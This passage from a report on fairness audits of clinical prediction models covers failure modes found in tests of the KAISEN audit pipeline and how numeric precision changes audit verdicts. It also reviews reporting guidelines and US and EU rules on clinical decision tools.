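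The choice of groups can also hide differences in care. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 healthcare studies. In 90% of them, researchers defined groups by demographic characteristics such as sex, race or age, and in only 5% by institutional factors such as the hospital's location or the type of scanner. Treatment and testing can vary as much between hospitals as between demographic groups, so an audit that covers several hospitals should report rates for each hospital.

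### How a broken audit can look clean

An audit can include many metrics and still fail without any sign. Roy and colleagues tested this by violating the assumptions of their own audit pipeline, KAISEN, on synthetic patients. They simulated 16 diseases with three sets of patients each, for 48 runs per test, and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, such as race, income and insurance.

One part of KAISEN is meant to explain a gap between groups. It alters the model inputs thought to carry information about group membership and measures how much the predictions change. It also measures how often predictions disagree with recorded outcomes in each group. From these results, it attributes the gap to the model or the outcome data, or reports no material disparity.

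KAISEN gave the correct answer in all 144 cases where it had the right inputs and there was at most one cause of disparity. In 48 runs where the model was at fault but KAISEN had the wrong inputs, it reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the disparity to the outcome data in the other 12. When the model and the data were both at fault, it reported the model in 21 runs and the data in 27, because it could give only one answer. The output contained no warning of either failure.

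Small groups caused a similar problem. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest detectable gap was 33 points, so the audit could easily have missed a real difference. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside every result, along with the inputs the audit examined.

Twelve of the 15 characteristics had too few patients, by their formula, for a test to reliably detect a gap as large as the one observed. Yet seven of those 12 gaps were statistically significant for every disease, probably because the significance test pooled three sets of patients. The detectable gap given by the formula is therefore a rough guide, and a confidence interval is more informative.

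An auditor should report error rates as well as calibration, because better calibration doesn't always narrow the gap in error rates between groups. In the tests, recalibrating each group's scores improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs, but it narrowed the gap in only 19 and widened it in 28. Setting a separate cutoff for each group narrowed the gap in every run.

A single audit may not stay valid, so KAISEN also includes an alarm for gaps that widen over time. At the standard setting, it detected 40 of 48 simulated changes and gave 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three sets of patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A hospital should therefore choose the alarm's setting using its own data.

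Roy and colleagues did not test unequal treatment. Their closest test randomly reversed about 40% of recorded outcomes for uninsured patients. By contrast, effective treatment and undertesting only remove bad outcomes from the record, and can affect some kinds of patients more than others. KAISEN's error rates use recorded outcomes, so it cannot detect a false pass caused by treatment.

### Verdicts that change with the arithmetic

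The same audit may also give a different verdict on a different computer. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records, cutoff and audit code the same and changed only how computers stored and processed the numbers. One of their four tasks was to predict 30-day readmission for patients with diabetes, using 19,938 hospital stays as test data.

Using standard 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic changed none of the 204,204 decisions that a small language model made across the four tasks. A faster, less precise setting changed about 40 decisions but none of the verdicts in the planned analysis.

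Compressing the numbers to 8 bits, which makes language models cheaper to run, had larger effects. It changed 822 (4%) of the small model's readmission flags, although that model predicted readmission barely better than chance. On an employment task, a larger language model using 32-bit numbers had an equalized odds gap between the sexes of 5.2 points and failed a fairness check that allowed 5. With 8-bit numbers, the gap was 3.9 points and the model passed.

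This does not show that the compressed model was fairer. The 95% interval for the original gap ran from 3.3 to 7.0 points, so an auditor using the three verdicts above would have reported "cannot tell". At the cutoffs chosen in advance, every verdict that changed between pass and fail in the study would also have been "cannot tell". Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors declare which computer settings are acceptable before scoring and run the model twice under each. For most clinical risk models, it should be enough to audit the version the hospital runs and record its settings. A reproducible verdict can still be wrong, because rerunning the model does not change who was treated or tested.

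### What guidelines and laws require

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for reporting on clinical prediction models. Chakradeo and colleagues write that such guidelines have made reporting on fairness mandatory, but Matos and colleagues find that TRIPOD+AI treats fairness metrics with "minimal specificity".

The checklist covers part of what an auditor needs. Under it, researchers should describe the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, and state whether they assessed the outcome consistently across sociodemographic groups. A careful reader could spot unequal treatment or testing from these details, but the checklist does not require treatment rates at equal risk or corrected error rates. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality of such studies, covers how researchers defined and measured the outcome, so a reviewer could use it to object to unequal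 testing.

US law does not specifically require hospitals to compare treatment or testing rates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* applies Section 1557 to clinical tools. It prohibits discrimination through their use and requires reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a characteristic that Section 1557 protects. The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* adds that hospitals must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from these tools. The rule on these tools took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025).

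Most clinical risk models use age or sex, so the duty to identify tools covers them. A model that uses none of the protected characteristics falls outside that duty, even if unequal treatment has distorted its predictions. The general prohibition still applies to it.

A separate US disclosure rule is about to end. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's intended use, training data, performance and known risks. They can help a hospital see what outcome a model predicts and which patients its developers studied, but they do not amount to a corrected audit.

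In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalized a rule that eliminates these disclosures, often called "model cards", according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the agency significantly scaled back its original plan but kept the removal of model cards. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect on December 27, 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027. After that, hospitals that want the same information will have to ask for it in their contracts.

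The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including systems for triaging emergency patients, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. These duties do not yet apply. The Act does not specifically mention treatment or testing rates, but a developer who uses recorded diagnoses as a measure of disease will have to put that assumption in writing.
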